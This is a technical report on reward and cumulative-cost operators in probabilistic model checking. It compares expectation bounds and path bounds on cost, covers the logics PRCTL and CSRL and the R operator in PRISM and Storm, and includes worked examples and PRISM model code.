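# Reward and cumulative-cost operators in probabilistic model checking

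## Markov models, temporal logic and costs

Probabilistic model checking is a formal verification technique for systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance, such as a wireless network that loses packets, a device whose parts wear out, or a protocol that breaks ties by flipping a coin. Formal verification establishes properties of a system by mathematically analysing a model of it rather than by running the system. The user supplies a model, which describes the system's possible states and the probability of each move between them, and a property stated in a formal language with an exact meaning, for example that the probability of a failure within 100 steps is at most 0.01. A program called a model checker then computes whether the model has the property. Unlike simulation, which covers only a sample of runs, this calculation covers every run the model allows, including runs too rare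 to turn up in a sample. The result applies only to the model, so a wrong probability in the model can make it wrong for the real system.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's chapter *Probabilistic Model Checking* dates the basic theory to the 1980s and lists uses from airbag controllers to cardiac pacemakers. Their 2025 survey of the same name describes twenty-five years of considerable growth in both the formalisms and their applications. Two widely used model checkers are PRISM, which the same three researchers develop, and Storm, an open-source program with a large Python toolkit around it.

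Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, divide the work of a probabilistic model checker into three steps. The program first expands a compact description of the model into an explicit one, with a full table of states and transition probabilities. It then simplifies this model and solves a set of equations for the required quantity. On request, it also produces diagnostic information, such as the best choice in each state. The compact description can be far smaller than the explicit model. Volk and colleagues use the example of a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500.

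A property that contains a bound is either true or false in a given state, while a query for the value itself returns a number. According to the *Syntax And Semantics* page of its manual, PRISM usually computes the value for all states of the model but by default reports only the value in the initial state.

### Chains, choices and continuous time

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), the simplest of the models, consists of a set of states, an initial state, and for each state a probability distribution over the next state. Labels such as "done" or "fail" mark the states that properties refer to. The chain moves in steps, and the probabilities for each step depend only on the current state.

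A DTMC with three states and four transitions can model an agent, such as a robot or a program, that tries to complete a task. The chain starts in the state "work". With probability 0.5 the attempt succeeds and the chain moves to "done", where it stays through a loop from "done" to itself. With probability 0.5 the attempt fails and the chain moves to "repair", then returns to "work" in the next step.

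A path, or trajectory, is one complete run of the model, given as an infinite sequence of states in which each step has a positive probability. In the example, some paths reach "done" after a number of repairs and stay there forever. One path alternates between "work" and "repair" forever and never reaches "done".

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the probability of a set of paths from finite sequences of states. The probability of a finite sequence is the product of its transition probabilities. The set of all infinite paths that begin with this sequence, its cylinder set, has the same probability, and these values determine the probability of every other set that the logics below can describe. In the example, the sequence work, repair, work, done has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of finishing after exactly n repairs is 0.5 to the power n + 1, and these probabilities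 sum to 1 over all n. So the agent finishes with probability 1, and the endless alternation between work and repair has probability 0 even though it is a path of the model. In PRISM, which also handles logics without probabilities, the query "do all paths reach done?" therefore returns no, while "does the chain reach done with probability 1?" returns yes.

Now the agent can choose between two actions in "work": "quick", which succeeds with probability 0.5 as before, and "careful", which succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent first picks an action, and the next state is then drawn from that action's distribution. This makes the model a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a state may have several actions, each with its own distribution, and a path records the actions as well as the states. A DTMC is an MDP with one action per state.

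*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial on MDPs by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses open choices to represent the designer's decisions, but also an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel processes run, and details that the modeller has left out. The best-case result is therefore the relevant one when an engineer controls the choice, and the worst-case result when a hostile environment does.

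A policy is a rule that resolves the choices by selecting an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on the history of the run so far. Policies are also called "strategies" in PRISM and "adversaries" by Forejt and colleagues. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. Forejt and colleagues give an example similar to the task above, in which a safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts the system, while a risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in complete failure. One policy they discuss tries the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and always uses the safe one after that, so it uses both randomness and memory.

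Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a DTMC, because only the random choices remain. Always choosing "quick" gives the three-state chain from the start of the example. The policy "quick on the first attempt, careful afterwards" gives a four-state chain, because the chain must distinguish the first visit to "work" from later ones. A set of paths in an MDP therefore has a probability only under a given policy. Without one, we can give only the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies.

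A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) has no discrete time steps. It stays in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time, and its transitions have rates instead of probabilities. A transition with rate r has an average delay of 1/r time units. When several transitions leave a state, the one whose delay ends first occurs, and each transition's probability of being first is proportional to its rate. The PRISM manual gives an example with three components, each of which fails at rate 0.1, and a single repair unit that works at rate 2. When one component is down, the other two fail at a combined rate of 0.2, so the repair finishes before the next failure with probability 2/2.2, or about 0.91. Timing alone determines which transition occurs, so a CTMC has no nondeterministic choices. CTMCs are common in models of queues, hardware reliability and biochemical reactions, where events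 can occur at any time.

### PCTL, CSL and the P operator

The property language has to connect facts about a state ("this is a failure state") with facts about a path ("a failure occurs within 100 steps"). Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the standard logic for DTMCs and MDPs, has a kind of formula for each.

```
state formula   f ::= true | a | !f | f & f | P~p [ g ]
path formula    g ::= X f | f U<=k f | f U f
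```

Here `a` is a label, `!` means "not", `&` means "and", `~` stands for one of <, <=, >= and >, `p` is a probability and `k` is a number of steps. `X f` holds on a path if `f` is true in the next state. `f1 U f2`, "until", holds if `f2` becomes true at some point and `f1` is true at every point before it. `f1 U<=k f2` also requires this to happen within `k` steps. Two abbreviations are common in practice. `F f` ("eventually f") is short for `true U f`, and `G f` ("always f") means that `f` is true at every point on the path.

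The P operator joins the levels. `P~p [ g ]` is true in a state if the set of paths that start there and satisfy `g` has a probability that meets the bound `~p`. So

```
P<=0.01 [ F<=100 fail ]
```

reads: from this state, the probability of reaching a failure state within 100 steps is at most 0.01. (PRISM's own syntax puts the label in quotation marks.) The bound covers the 100 steps together, not each step. If a system fails with probability 0.0001 at every step, independently, it fails within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.9999^100, about 0.00995, and just satisfies the formula. Over 200 steps the probability is about 0.0198, and the same bound with a deadline of 200 is false. A path with one failure also counts exactly as much as a path with fifty, because the event "a failure occurs" either happens on a path or does not.

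A formula that uses P to bound a probability is true or false in each state, so it can appear inside another formula. In an example from the PRISM manual, `P>=0.99 [ F<=10 "base" ]` is true in the states from which a system gets back to its base within 10 time units with probability at least 0.99. If this formula is named "safe_return", then `P=? [ G "safe_return" ]` is the probability that the system always stays in such states. Writing `P=?` returns the probability instead of checking it against a bound.

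Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) is the counterpart for CTMCs. Its grammar is nearly the same, but the time bound on "until" is in real time, so `P<=0.01 [ F<=100 fail ]` on a CTMC refers to 100 time units, during which any number of transitions may happen. The bound can also be a non-integer such as 6.5, or an interval such as 10 to 20. CSL also adds a long-run operator, S. The formula `S<0.05 [ f ]` holds if the long-run probability of being in an `f` state is below 0.05.

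On an MDP a bound needs one more convention, since each policy yields its own probability. In PRISM, `P~p [ g ]` is true only if the probability meets the bound under every policy. In the example, take the event that the agent finishes within 3 steps, which leaves time for two attempts with a repair between them. Always choosing "quick" gives 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, always choosing "careful" gives 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and one attempt of each kind gives 0.9. Then:

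- `P>=0.7 [ F<=3 "done" ]` is true, since even the worst policy reaches 0.75.
- `P>=0.9 [ F<=3 "done" ]` is false, because of the policy that always chooses "quick".
- `P<0.9 [ F<=3 "done" ]` is false as well, because of the policy that always chooses "careful".

The last two formulas are both false, which surprises newcomers. On a Markov chain, one of them would have to be true, but on an MDP a bound is false whenever some policy violates it. `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` compute the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies, here 0.75 and 0.96, and PRISM can also produce a policy that attains the optimum. When the nondeterministic choices represent an unknown environment, users want a bound that holds for every policy, because it then holds whatever the environment does.

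### Costs on states and transitions

Engineers often care about quantities such as energy, money, waiting time or the number of lost messages. To represent these, the modeller adds a reward structure, which attaches non-negative numbers to states, transitions or both. In an MDP, a transition's number can depend on the action. The numbers are called rewards even when they represent something undesirable. According to the PRISM manual, this usage comes from the classical literature on MDPs, and the numbers can represent costs equally well.

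Along a path the numbers add up. For a DTMC or an MDP, the total over the first k steps is

```
sum over j = 0, 1, ..., k-1 of  [ state reward of s_j + reward of the transition from s_j to s_(j+1) ]
```

where s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on are the states of the path. A chain that stays in a state for five steps, by looping back to it, collects that state's reward five times. The state it occupies at the very end, s_k, does not count yet.

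In a CTMC the time spent in a state varies, and a state reward is a rate, so spending t time units in a state with reward r adds r × t to the total. A transition reward is still a fixed amount added each time the transition is taken. If a repair lasts half an hour on average and costs 6 per hour, its average cost is 3. With a reward of 1 in every state of a CTMC, the total is the elapsed time. With a reward of 1 on every transition labelled "fail" and 0 elsewhere, it is the number of failures. A model can have several named reward structures, so the same path can have a duration, an energy use and a failure count.

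In the running example, an attempt with "quick" costs 1, an attempt with "careful" costs 4, and a repair costs 3. The state "done" costs nothing, because a path that reaches it stays there for ever, and any positive cost there would make the path's total infinite.

### The example in PRISM

A module in a PRISM model declares variables, whose values make up the state, and commands, which describe how the values change. Each command has an action name in square brackets, a condition under which it applies, and a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A primed variable, such as `s'`, denotes the value after the step.

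```
mdp

module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 = work, 1 = repair, 2 = done

  [quick]   s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=1);
  [careful] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=1);
  [fix]     s=1 -> (s'=0);
  []        s=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "done" = s=2;

rewards "cost"
  [quick]   true : 1;
  [careful] true : 4;
  [fix]     true : 3;
endrewards
```

Two commands apply when `s=0`, and in an MDP this overlap creates the choice. In the reward block, each line names an action, a condition on the state (`true` means any state) and an amount. The costs are attached to transitions because the cost of a step from "work" depends on the action. A line without square brackets would attach its amount to states instead.

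The chain for the policy that always chooses "quick" has a text of its own:

```
dtmc

module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 = work, 1 = repair, 2 = done

  [] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=0);
  [] s=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "done" = s=2;

rewards "cost"
  s=0 : 1;
  s=1 : 3;
endrewards
```

Changing the word `mdp` to `dtmc` in the first model is not enough. When commands overlap in a DTMC, PRISM picks one uniformly at random, so the agent would choose "quick" or "careful" with equal probability and succeed with probability 0.65 per attempt.

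With only one way of working, every step out of "work" costs 1, and the costs can be moved from the transitions to the states without changing the total along any path over any number of steps. The placement does matter for one kind of query, the cost of the state that the chain occupies at a given instant, because that cost does not include transition costs.

In this chain, the path that succeeds at once costs 1. One repair brings the total to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and a path with n repairs costs 1 + 4n and has probability 0.5^(n + 1). Under the policy that always chooses "careful", the totals are 4, 11, 18 and so on, with probabilities 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on. The total has no upper bound under either policy, because a path can always include one more repair, but large totals are unlikely. PCTL and CSL formulas constrain which states a path visits and when, but not its total cost, so PRISM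 and Storm add an R operator for rewards to these logics. This report covers what one can state and compute about the sum of costs along a path, both for one chain and for every policy of an MDP at once.

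## Two ways to put cost into a logic

The requirement that a task cost at most 5 is ambiguous on a Markov chain, because the total cost varies from path to path. There are two common ways to make it exact. One requires the expected cost, which is the average total over all paths weighted by their probabilities, to be at most c. The other puts a limit b on each path's total inside a path formula and requires the paths that exceed it to have a combined probability of at most p.

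```
expectation bound:   E[total] <= c
path bound:          P(total > b) <= p
```

The expectation form averages cost over all paths and then compares the average with the limit, so low-cost paths can offset high-cost ones. The path form compares each path's cost with the limit and then adds up the probabilities of the paths that stay within it, so a path that exceeds the limit by 1 counts the same as an equally likely path that exceeds it by 1,000. People often confuse the two forms, partly because an informal phrase like "expected to stay under budget" fits both.

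### Performability and CSRL

Path bounds on cost entered temporal logic through the study of fault-tolerant computers. According to Baier, Haverkort and colleagues (2002) in *Automated Performance and Dependability Evaluation Using Model Checking*, machines that keep running at a reduced level after a part fails made it hard to separate how fast a system was from whether it worked. In the late 1970s and early 1980s this led to the concept of performability, which is how well a system performs over a finite period, taking failures and repairs into account. The usual model was a CTMC with a reward rate in each state. The computer scientist John F. Meyer measured performability by the probability, for each r, of accumulating a reward of at most r by time t. The mean reward alone does not determine this distribution.

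Their example is a computer with three processors and a voter that takes the majority result. If each state's reward is the number of working processors, the total measures the computing capacity delivered. If the reward is the cost of replacing what has failed, the total for the same chain is the maintenance cost.

Engineers had good languages for describing such models, but according to Baier and colleagues they mostly specified the quantity they wanted informally, or altered the model by hand to fit each new question. The logic CSRL (continuous stochastic reward logic), which Baier, Haverkort and colleagues (2000), in *On the Logical Characterisation of Performability Properties*, introduced, extends CSL to Markov chains with rewards. It gives the path operators a second interval:

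```
f1 U[t1,t2][r1,r2] f2
```

This is CSL's until with the time interval from t1 to t2 and one more condition: the reward accumulated by the time the path meets `f2` has to be between r1 and r2. Two of the tutorial's examples, in the text notation of a later tool (where `tt` means "true"), are:

- `P{>=0.95}[ tt U[60,60][0,200] tt ]`: with probability at least 0.95, the total cost at time 60 is at most 200. The condition on states is trivially true, so only the cost can make a path fail. This is Meyer's distribution written as a formula.
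- `P{<0.08}[ up3 U[0,30][7,inf] (down || up2) ]`: with probability below 0.08, the machine consumes at least 7 units of energy with all three processors working before a component fails, and the failure comes within 30 time units.

Reward acts here like a second clock that runs at a different speed in each state. If every state has a positive reward, one can swap time and reward, which turns a formula with only a reward bound into an ordinary CSL formula on a rescaled chain.

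The 2002 tutorial proposes adding three operators to CSRL, for the expected reward in the long run, at an instant and over an interval. It describes them as orthogonal to the path bounds and calls checking them "rather straightforward". For an until formula with both a time bound and a reward bound, it compares three numerical methods. Only one has an error bound known in advance, and it needs a lot of memory. By the time of *Performability assessment by model checking of Markov reward models* (Baier, Cloth and colleagues, 2010), there were five numerical methods for this problem.

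### PRCTL

The discrete-time counterpart is PRCTL, which is PCTL with reward constraints. Andova, Hermanns and Katoen (2004), in *Discrete-time rewards model-checked*, presented it at a workshop in 2003, with a cost model of the zeroconf network protocol as the illustration. It has both kinds of bound. The grammar below follows the syntax of MRMC, a tool that accepts PRCTL and CSRL formulas directly and that Zapreev and Jansen (2011), in *Markov Reward Model Checker*, document:

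```
state formula   f ::= (as in PCTL) | E[a,b][f] | E[n][a,b][f]
                                   | C[n][a,b][f] | Y[n][a,b][f]
path formula    g ::= (as in PCTL) | f U[m,n][a,b] f
```

m and n are numbers of steps, and [a,b] is the interval in which the reward must lie. The four new state formulas all concern expectations, and each counts only the reward earned in states where `f` is true. If `f` is `tt`, all reward is counted.

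- `E[a,b][f]`: in the long run, the expected reward per step is between a and b.
- `E[n][a,b][f]`: the expected reward per step over the first n steps is between a and b.
- `C[n][a,b][f]`: the expected reward of the state occupied at step n is between a and b.
- `Y[n][a,b][f]`: the expected total over the first n steps is between a and b.

The path formula `f1 U[m,n][a,b] f2` puts the cost bound on the path. A path satisfies it if `f1` holds until the path reaches a state satisfying `f2`, in between m and n steps and with a total cost between a and b.

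The MRMC manual illustrates reward bounds with a game. A biased four-sided die shows 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The player keeps tossing, loses on a 1, and wins on a 4 if the total is then between 5 and 50. Each outcome is a state whose reward is the number shown. The chain returns to the tossing state after each outcome, so 100 tosses take 199 steps. The property to check is whether the probability of winning within 100 tosses is above one half.

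```
P{>0.5}[ !loss U[0,199][5,50] goal ]
```

MRMC computes a probability of 0.0648, so the formula is false. Without the condition on the total, the player would only need to get a 4 before a 1, which has probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The reward interval reduces the probability of winning by about two thirds. None of the four expectation operators could have answered this question, because an average total does not determine how often the total is in the right range at the right moment.

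### The R operator

PRISM adopted the approach based on expectations. According to its change log, partial support for costs first appeared in development versions in October 2004. For CTMCs, this covered expected reward up to a target, within a time bound, at an instant and in the long run. For DTMCs and MDPs, it covered only expected reward up to a target. PRISM added time-bounded expected reward for DTMCs in 2008 and for MDPs in 2014. *Quantitative analysis with the probabilistic model checker PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2005) describes the new operator, R, as working very much like P and S.

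```
R<=5 [ F "done" ]            is the expected cost until done at most 5?
R=? [ F "done" ]             what is the expected cost until done?
Rmin=? [ F "done" ]          the smallest expected cost over all policies
Rmax=? [ F "done" ]          the largest expected cost over all policies
R{"cost"}<=5 [ F "done" ]    the same as the first, for the structure "cost"
```

As with P, a bound on an MDP must hold under every policy, so `R<=5` is true when the largest expected cost is at most 5. Since November 2006, a PRISM model has been able to contain several reward structures, and the name in braces selects one. If the user omits the name, PRISM uses the first structure in the file.

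Storm's *Properties* page calls Storm's format an "extended subset" of PRISM's, and the R operator carries over almost unchanged. The long-run average is written `LRA` instead of `S`. Storm also has a shortcut, `T`, for expected time, so the modeller doesn't have to add a reward of 1 to every state.

Most of PRCTL translates into this syntax. Each interval in the table starts at 0. For an interval that starts at a higher value `a`, the user adds a second formula with `R>=a`.

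| PRCTL | PRISM and Storm |
|---|---|
| `E[0,b][tt]` | `R<=b [ S ]` in PRISM, `R<=b [ LRA ]` in Storm |
| `E[n][0,b][tt]` | no operator of its own; `R<=b*n [ C<=n ]`, with the product worked out |
| `C[n][0,b][tt]` | `R<=b [ I=n ]` |
| `Y[n][0,b][tt]` | `R<=b [ C<=n ]` |
| `f1 U[0,n][0,b] f2` inside P | no R formula |
| no operator | `R<=b [ F f ]` |

The letter C has different meanings in PRCTL and PRISM, which can confuse readers who move between papers and tool manuals. In PRCTL, C is the reward at one step, which PRISM writes as `I=n`. PRISM's `C<=n` is the cumulative total, which PRCTL writes as `Y`.

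The R operator also has no place for the state formula `f` that restricts where rewards count. A PRISM user gets the same effect with a separate reward structure. For the repair costs alone in the running example, this is enough:

```
rewards "repair_cost"
  s=1 : 3;
endrewards
```

Then `R{"repair_cost"}<=20 [ C<=100 ]` expresses the same property as the PRCTL formula `Y[100][0,20][repair]`, as long as a condition on the model's variables can identify the states whose cost is counted. PRCTL also allows `f` to be a probabilistic formula, which a reward structure cannot express directly. For example, `f` can limit the count to cost incurred in states from which success is unlikely.

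PRCTL has no entry in the last row of the table because all four of its expectation operators refer either to a fixed number of steps or to the long run. It therefore cannot directly express the expected cost until a goal is reached, which is the natural quantity to check for a task that ends. If the chain stops incurring costs once it reaches the goal, `Y[n]` with a large n approximates this expected cost.

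The more serious gap is that R has no counterpart to the reward-bounded until. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties* page, R concerns expected values. To bound the cost of individual paths, a PRISM user typically adds a variable to the model that tracks the cost accumulated so far, then writes an ordinary P formula about that variable. Storm also accepts cost bounds inside path formulas, although its page on properties lists only time bounds.

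In MRMC, a bound on the mean cost or on the cost along a path is a single formula, but the model must be supplied as a list of numbered states and transitions, and the reward logics work only on chains without choices. PRISM has been able to export models in MRMC's format since 2006, so users need not write the list by hand. In PRISM itself, the mean takes one line, but a path bound requires changing the model. Path bounds also make sense for MDPs. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) uses PRCTL's reward-bounded until on MDPs with two versions of P, one requiring the bound under every policy and the other under at least one.

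### Two agents with the same mean

Take two agents that each carry out a task once. The steady agent always costs 5. The erratic agent costs nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and 500 in the remaining one. In PRISM the erratic agent looks like this:

```
dtmc

module erratic
  s : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 = start, 1 = expensive run, 2 = done

  [] s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> true;
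endmodule

label "done" = s=2;

rewards "cost"
  s=1 : 500;
endrewards
```

The steady agent goes straight from "start" to "done" and has a cost of 5 in "start". For both, `R=? [ F "done" ]` returns 5, since 0.01 × 500 = 5, and `R<=5 [ F "done" ]` is true. No lower or upper bound on this expected cost can tell them apart. The path bound `P{>=0.995}[ tt U[0,2][0,50] done ]`, which requires the agent to finish within two steps at a cost of at most 50 with probability at least 0.995, does separate them. Other choices of the two numbers give other verdicts:

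| Requirement | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| mean cost at most 5 | true (5) | true (5) |
| cost at most 50 with probability at least 0.995 | true (1) | false (0.99) |
| cost at most 50 with probability at least 0.99 | true (1) | true (0.99) |
| cost at most 4 with probability at least 0.99 | false (0) | true (0.99) |

The last row may look perverse because the path bound accepts only the erratic agent. With a budget of 4, that agent overspends by 496 once in a hundred runs, while the steady agent overspends by 1 every time. The path bound also does not depend on the size of the rare loss. If the expensive run cost 50,000 instead of 500, the erratic agent's verdicts in the last three rows would stay the same, but its mean would rise to 500 and it would fail `R<=5`.

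The right form depends on whether low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. Someone paying for 100,000 runs will pay about 500,000 with either agent and can reasonably look only at the mean. The mean is not enough for someone who cannot survive a single loss of 500, because the erratic agent incurs at least one such loss in 100 runs with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 0.63.

A bound on the mean also limits the probability of expensive paths. Costs are non-negative, so by Markov's inequality a mean of at most 5 limits the probability of a cost of b or more to 5/b. For b = 500 the limit is 0.01, which is exactly the erratic agent's probability of costing that much. In practice, bounding paths this way is too restrictive. To guarantee through the mean alone that a cost of 50 or more has probability at most 0.001, the mean would have to be at most 0.05, which would rule out the steady agent even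 though it never costs more than 5. Conversely, a path bound with p above 0 implies nothing about the mean unless the cost of a single run is capped.

One can also ask for the expected remaining cost in every state the agent may reach, instead of only at the start. PRISM has a filter for this:

```
filter(forall, R{"cost"}<=5 [ F "done" ])
```

The steady agent passes. The erratic agent fails because its expected remaining cost in the state "expensive run" is 500. The formula covers only expected remaining cost, not what the path has cost so far, so an agent that has already spent 499 and expects to spend 4 more still passes.

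Requiring both a mean cost of at most 5 and a cost of at most 50 with probability at least 0.995 rejects the erratic agent and accepts the steady one. It also accepts an agent whose cost is 0 in 199 runs out of 200 and 1,000 in the other. To exclude this agent, the user has to lower the tolerated probability or add a second path bound with a higher budget and a smaller p.

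## Expected cost over a period, at an instant and up to a goal

The query `R=? [ F "done" ]`, which returned 5 for both the steady and the erratic agent, is one of several forms of the R operator. Each form assigns a number to every path, and the operator computes the expected value of that number. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2007), in *Stochastic Model Checking*, define most of these forms for Markov chains, and Forejt and colleagues do so for MDPs. Write c(i) for the cost of step i on a path s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, meaning the state cost of s_i plus the cost of the transition from s_i to s_(i+1). Then the four basic forms are:

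```
I=t      the state cost of s_t
C<=t     c(0) + c(1) + ... + c(t-1)
F goal   c(0) + ... + c(k-1), where s_k is the first goal state;
         infinity if the path never reaches a goal state
C        c(0) + c(1) + c(2) + ... without end
```

Reward operators can express instantaneous, cumulative, reachability and total reward. The PRISM manual gives examples for a disk-drive controller that queues incoming requests and loses those that arrive when the queue is full. If each state's reward is the current queue length, `R<4.4 [ I=100 ]` is true when the expected length exactly 100 time units from now is below 4.4. If each lost request has a reward of 1, `R=? [ C<=15.5 ]` is the expected number of requests lost within 15.5 time units, and `R=? [ C ]` is the expected number ever lost. On a DTMC or an MDP, the times in these properties must be whole numbers of steps.

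### At an instant and over a period

Take the running example with the policy that always chooses "quick". Being in "work" costs 1, being in "repair" costs 3, and "done" costs nothing. One way to find the expected cost at each step is to follow the probabilities forward from the start:

| Step t | Probability of "work" | Probability of "repair" | Expected cost `I=t` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
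| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |

The expected cost over the first four steps, `C<=4`, is the sum of the last column, 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 3.75. This sum excludes the cost of the state at step 4.

Averaging over the paths gives the same expected cost. With probability 0.5 the agent finishes at once, at a cost of 1. With probability 0.25 it needs one repair, and the total cost is 5. With the remaining probability of 0.25 it fails twice, and the four steps cost 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 8. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 + 1.25 + 2 = 3.75.

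The expected cost at an instant goes up and down here because the agent can only be in "repair" at odd steps. `R<=1 [ I=t ]` is true for t = 0, 2 and 3 and false for t = 1. To bound the instantaneous cost at all times, one has to check every t or find the largest value.

Model checkers can also work backwards from the end, which yields the answer for every starting state at once. Let x_n(s) be the expected value when the chain is in state s with n steps left, and let c(s) be the expected cost of one step from s. The recursions are:

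```
I:   x_0(s) = state cost of s
     x_n(s) = sum over s' of  P(s,s') * x_(n-1)(s')

C:   x_0(s) = 0
     x_n(s) = c(s) + sum over s' of  P(s,s') * x_(n-1)(s')
```

Both average over the next state. The recursion for C also adds the cost of the current step, while the one for I only looks up a cost at the very end. For C in the example:

| Steps left | From "work" | From "repair" |
|---|---|---|
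| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 |
| 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.75 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

### Up to a goal

`F "done"` has no deadline, so there is no last step from which to work backwards. Instead, the expected costs have to satisfy one linear equation per state:

```
x(work)   = 1 + 0.5 * x(repair) + 0.5 * x(done)
x(repair) = 3 + x(work)
x(done)   = 0
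```

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives x(work) = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + x(work)) = 2.5 + 0.5 × x(work), so x(work) = 5. The expected cost from "repair" is 3 + 5 = 8. The list of paths in the first section also gives 5 for "work", since a run with n repairs costs 1 + 4n and the expected number of repairs is 1.

In this chain, the cost over a period approaches the cost up to the goal as the period grows. `C<=4` is 3.75, `C<=10` is about 4.84 and `C<=20` is about 4.995. Repeating the recursion for C until the values settle is therefore a way to solve the equations for F. This is the idea behind value iteration, one of the two families of algorithms that *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) discusses for such queries. The section on solvers covers when it is safe to stop.

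For F, PRISM leaves out the goal state's own cost but includes the cost of the transition into it. If the modeller attached a delivery fee of 2 to the state "done", `R=? [ F "done" ]` would still return 5. The same query returns 0 if the model starts in a goal state, whatever that state costs. To include the fee, the modeller can attach it to the transition into "done" or to a separate "deliver" state added before "done".

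The goal can also be more than one state to reach. PRISM accepts any formula from the co-safe fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for properties of single paths. A co-safe formula is one that a path satisfies within finitely many steps and that remains satisfied whatever happens afterwards. In PRISM's syntax this means formulas whose temporal operators are only F, U and X. The cost accumulates until the path first satisfies the formula. Two examples from the manual are:

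```
R=? [ F (goal=1 & F goal=2) ]     cost until goal 1 and, after it, goal 2
Rmin=? [ loc!=4 U loc=1 ]         least cost to reach location 1
                                  without passing through location 4
```

To compute such a value, a tool can extend the state with a record of how much of the formula the path has already satisfied, then solve an ordinary F query on the larger model. Suppose the agent starts a new task after every "done" and always chooses "quick". The expected cost until it completes two tasks is 5 + 5 = 10, and the query for it is `R=? [ F ("done" & X F "done") ]`. Without the X, the result is 5, because F includes the present state, so the first visit to "done" satisfies both halves of the formula.

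### With a choice of action

For the minimum and maximum expected cost on an MDP, the equations remain the same except that each state takes the minimum or the maximum over its actions. The agent in "work" can now also choose "careful", which costs 4 and fails with probability 0.2. With x for the expected cost from "work", the equations are:

```
Rmin:   x = min( 1 + 0.5*(3 + x),  4 + 0.2*(3 + x) )
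Rmax:   x = max( 1 + 0.5*(3 + x),  4 + 0.2*(3 + x) )
```

Always choosing "quick" gives x = 5. Always choosing "careful" gives x = 4.6 + 0.2x, so x = 4.6/0.8 = 5.75. At x = 5, "careful" gives 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, which is greater than 5, so 5 is the minimum. At x = 5.75, "quick" gives 1 + 0.5 × 8.75 = 5.375, which is less than 5.75, so 5.75 is the maximum. `Rmin=? [ F "done" ]` therefore returns 5 and `Rmax=? [ F "done" ]` returns 5.75, so the bound `R<=5.5 [ F "done" ]` is false.

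A second reward structure can measure time in the same model:

```
rewards "steps"
  true : 1;
endrewards
```

`R{"steps"}=? [ F "done" ]` then counts steps, with a minimum of 1.5 under "careful" and a maximum of 3 under "quick", so the policy with the lower expected cost also takes more steps. Writing `[] true : 1;` in the same place is an easy mistake. Empty brackets restrict the reward to transitions without an action name, as Parker, a PRISM developer, explained in reply to a user's question in *Rewards & Properties Expressions* (Sarwar, 2024). In the running example, the only such transition is the loop at "done", so the count up to the goal would be 0.

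For F, a memoryless policy is enough to reach the minimum or the maximum, but Forejt and colleagues show that this fails for the forms with a fixed time. In their example, a state with reward 1 has a loop to itself and an exit to a state with reward 2, which leads to a state with reward 0. Taking the loop twice and then leaving gives the highest reward at step 3. A memoryless policy cannot do this reliably because it cannot count how many times it has taken the loop.

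A deadline has the same effect on cumulative cost. If the cost of a repair in the running example rises from 3 to 5, "careful" has the lower expected cost of finishing the task, at 6.25 against 7 for "quick". Over the first six steps alone, however, always choosing "quick" costs 6.125 and always choosing "careful" costs 6.2. The best policy for these six steps chooses "careful" on the first attempt and "quick" on all later ones, and costs 6.05. The six-step total excludes the attempts that follow the last repair in the period, so near the deadline a low-cost attempt with a high risk of failure looks better than it is. A limit written as `C<=t` treats a cost postponed past t the same as a cost avoided, so a policy optimised against such a limit will postpone costs where this lowers the total.

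Forejt and colleagues also show how to reduce both timed forms to the form F by adding a step counter to the state and making the end of the count the goal. Memoryless policies on this larger model correspond to step-counting policies on the original one. The recursions do not require building the larger model.

### Continuous time

In a CTMC the number of transitions within t time units is itself random, so the recursions above do not apply directly. The standard method, uniformisation, first turns the CTMC into a DTMC. Choose a rate q that is at least as high as the total rate out of any state, and imagine a clock that ticks at random with rate q. At each tick the chain takes each of its transitions with probability (transition rate)/q, and with the probability left over it stays where it is. Looked at in this way, the chain behaves exactly as before, but it moves only at ticks. The number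 of ticks by time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean q × t. If r_k is the expected cost rate after k ticks, then, for costs on states:

```
I=t    =  sum over k = 0, 1, 2, ...  of  Prob(exactly k ticks by t) * r_k
C<=t   =  sum over k = 0, 1, 2, ...  of  (1/q) * Prob(more than k ticks by t) * r_k
```

The factor in the second line is the expected time, up to t, that the chain spends between tick k and the next one.

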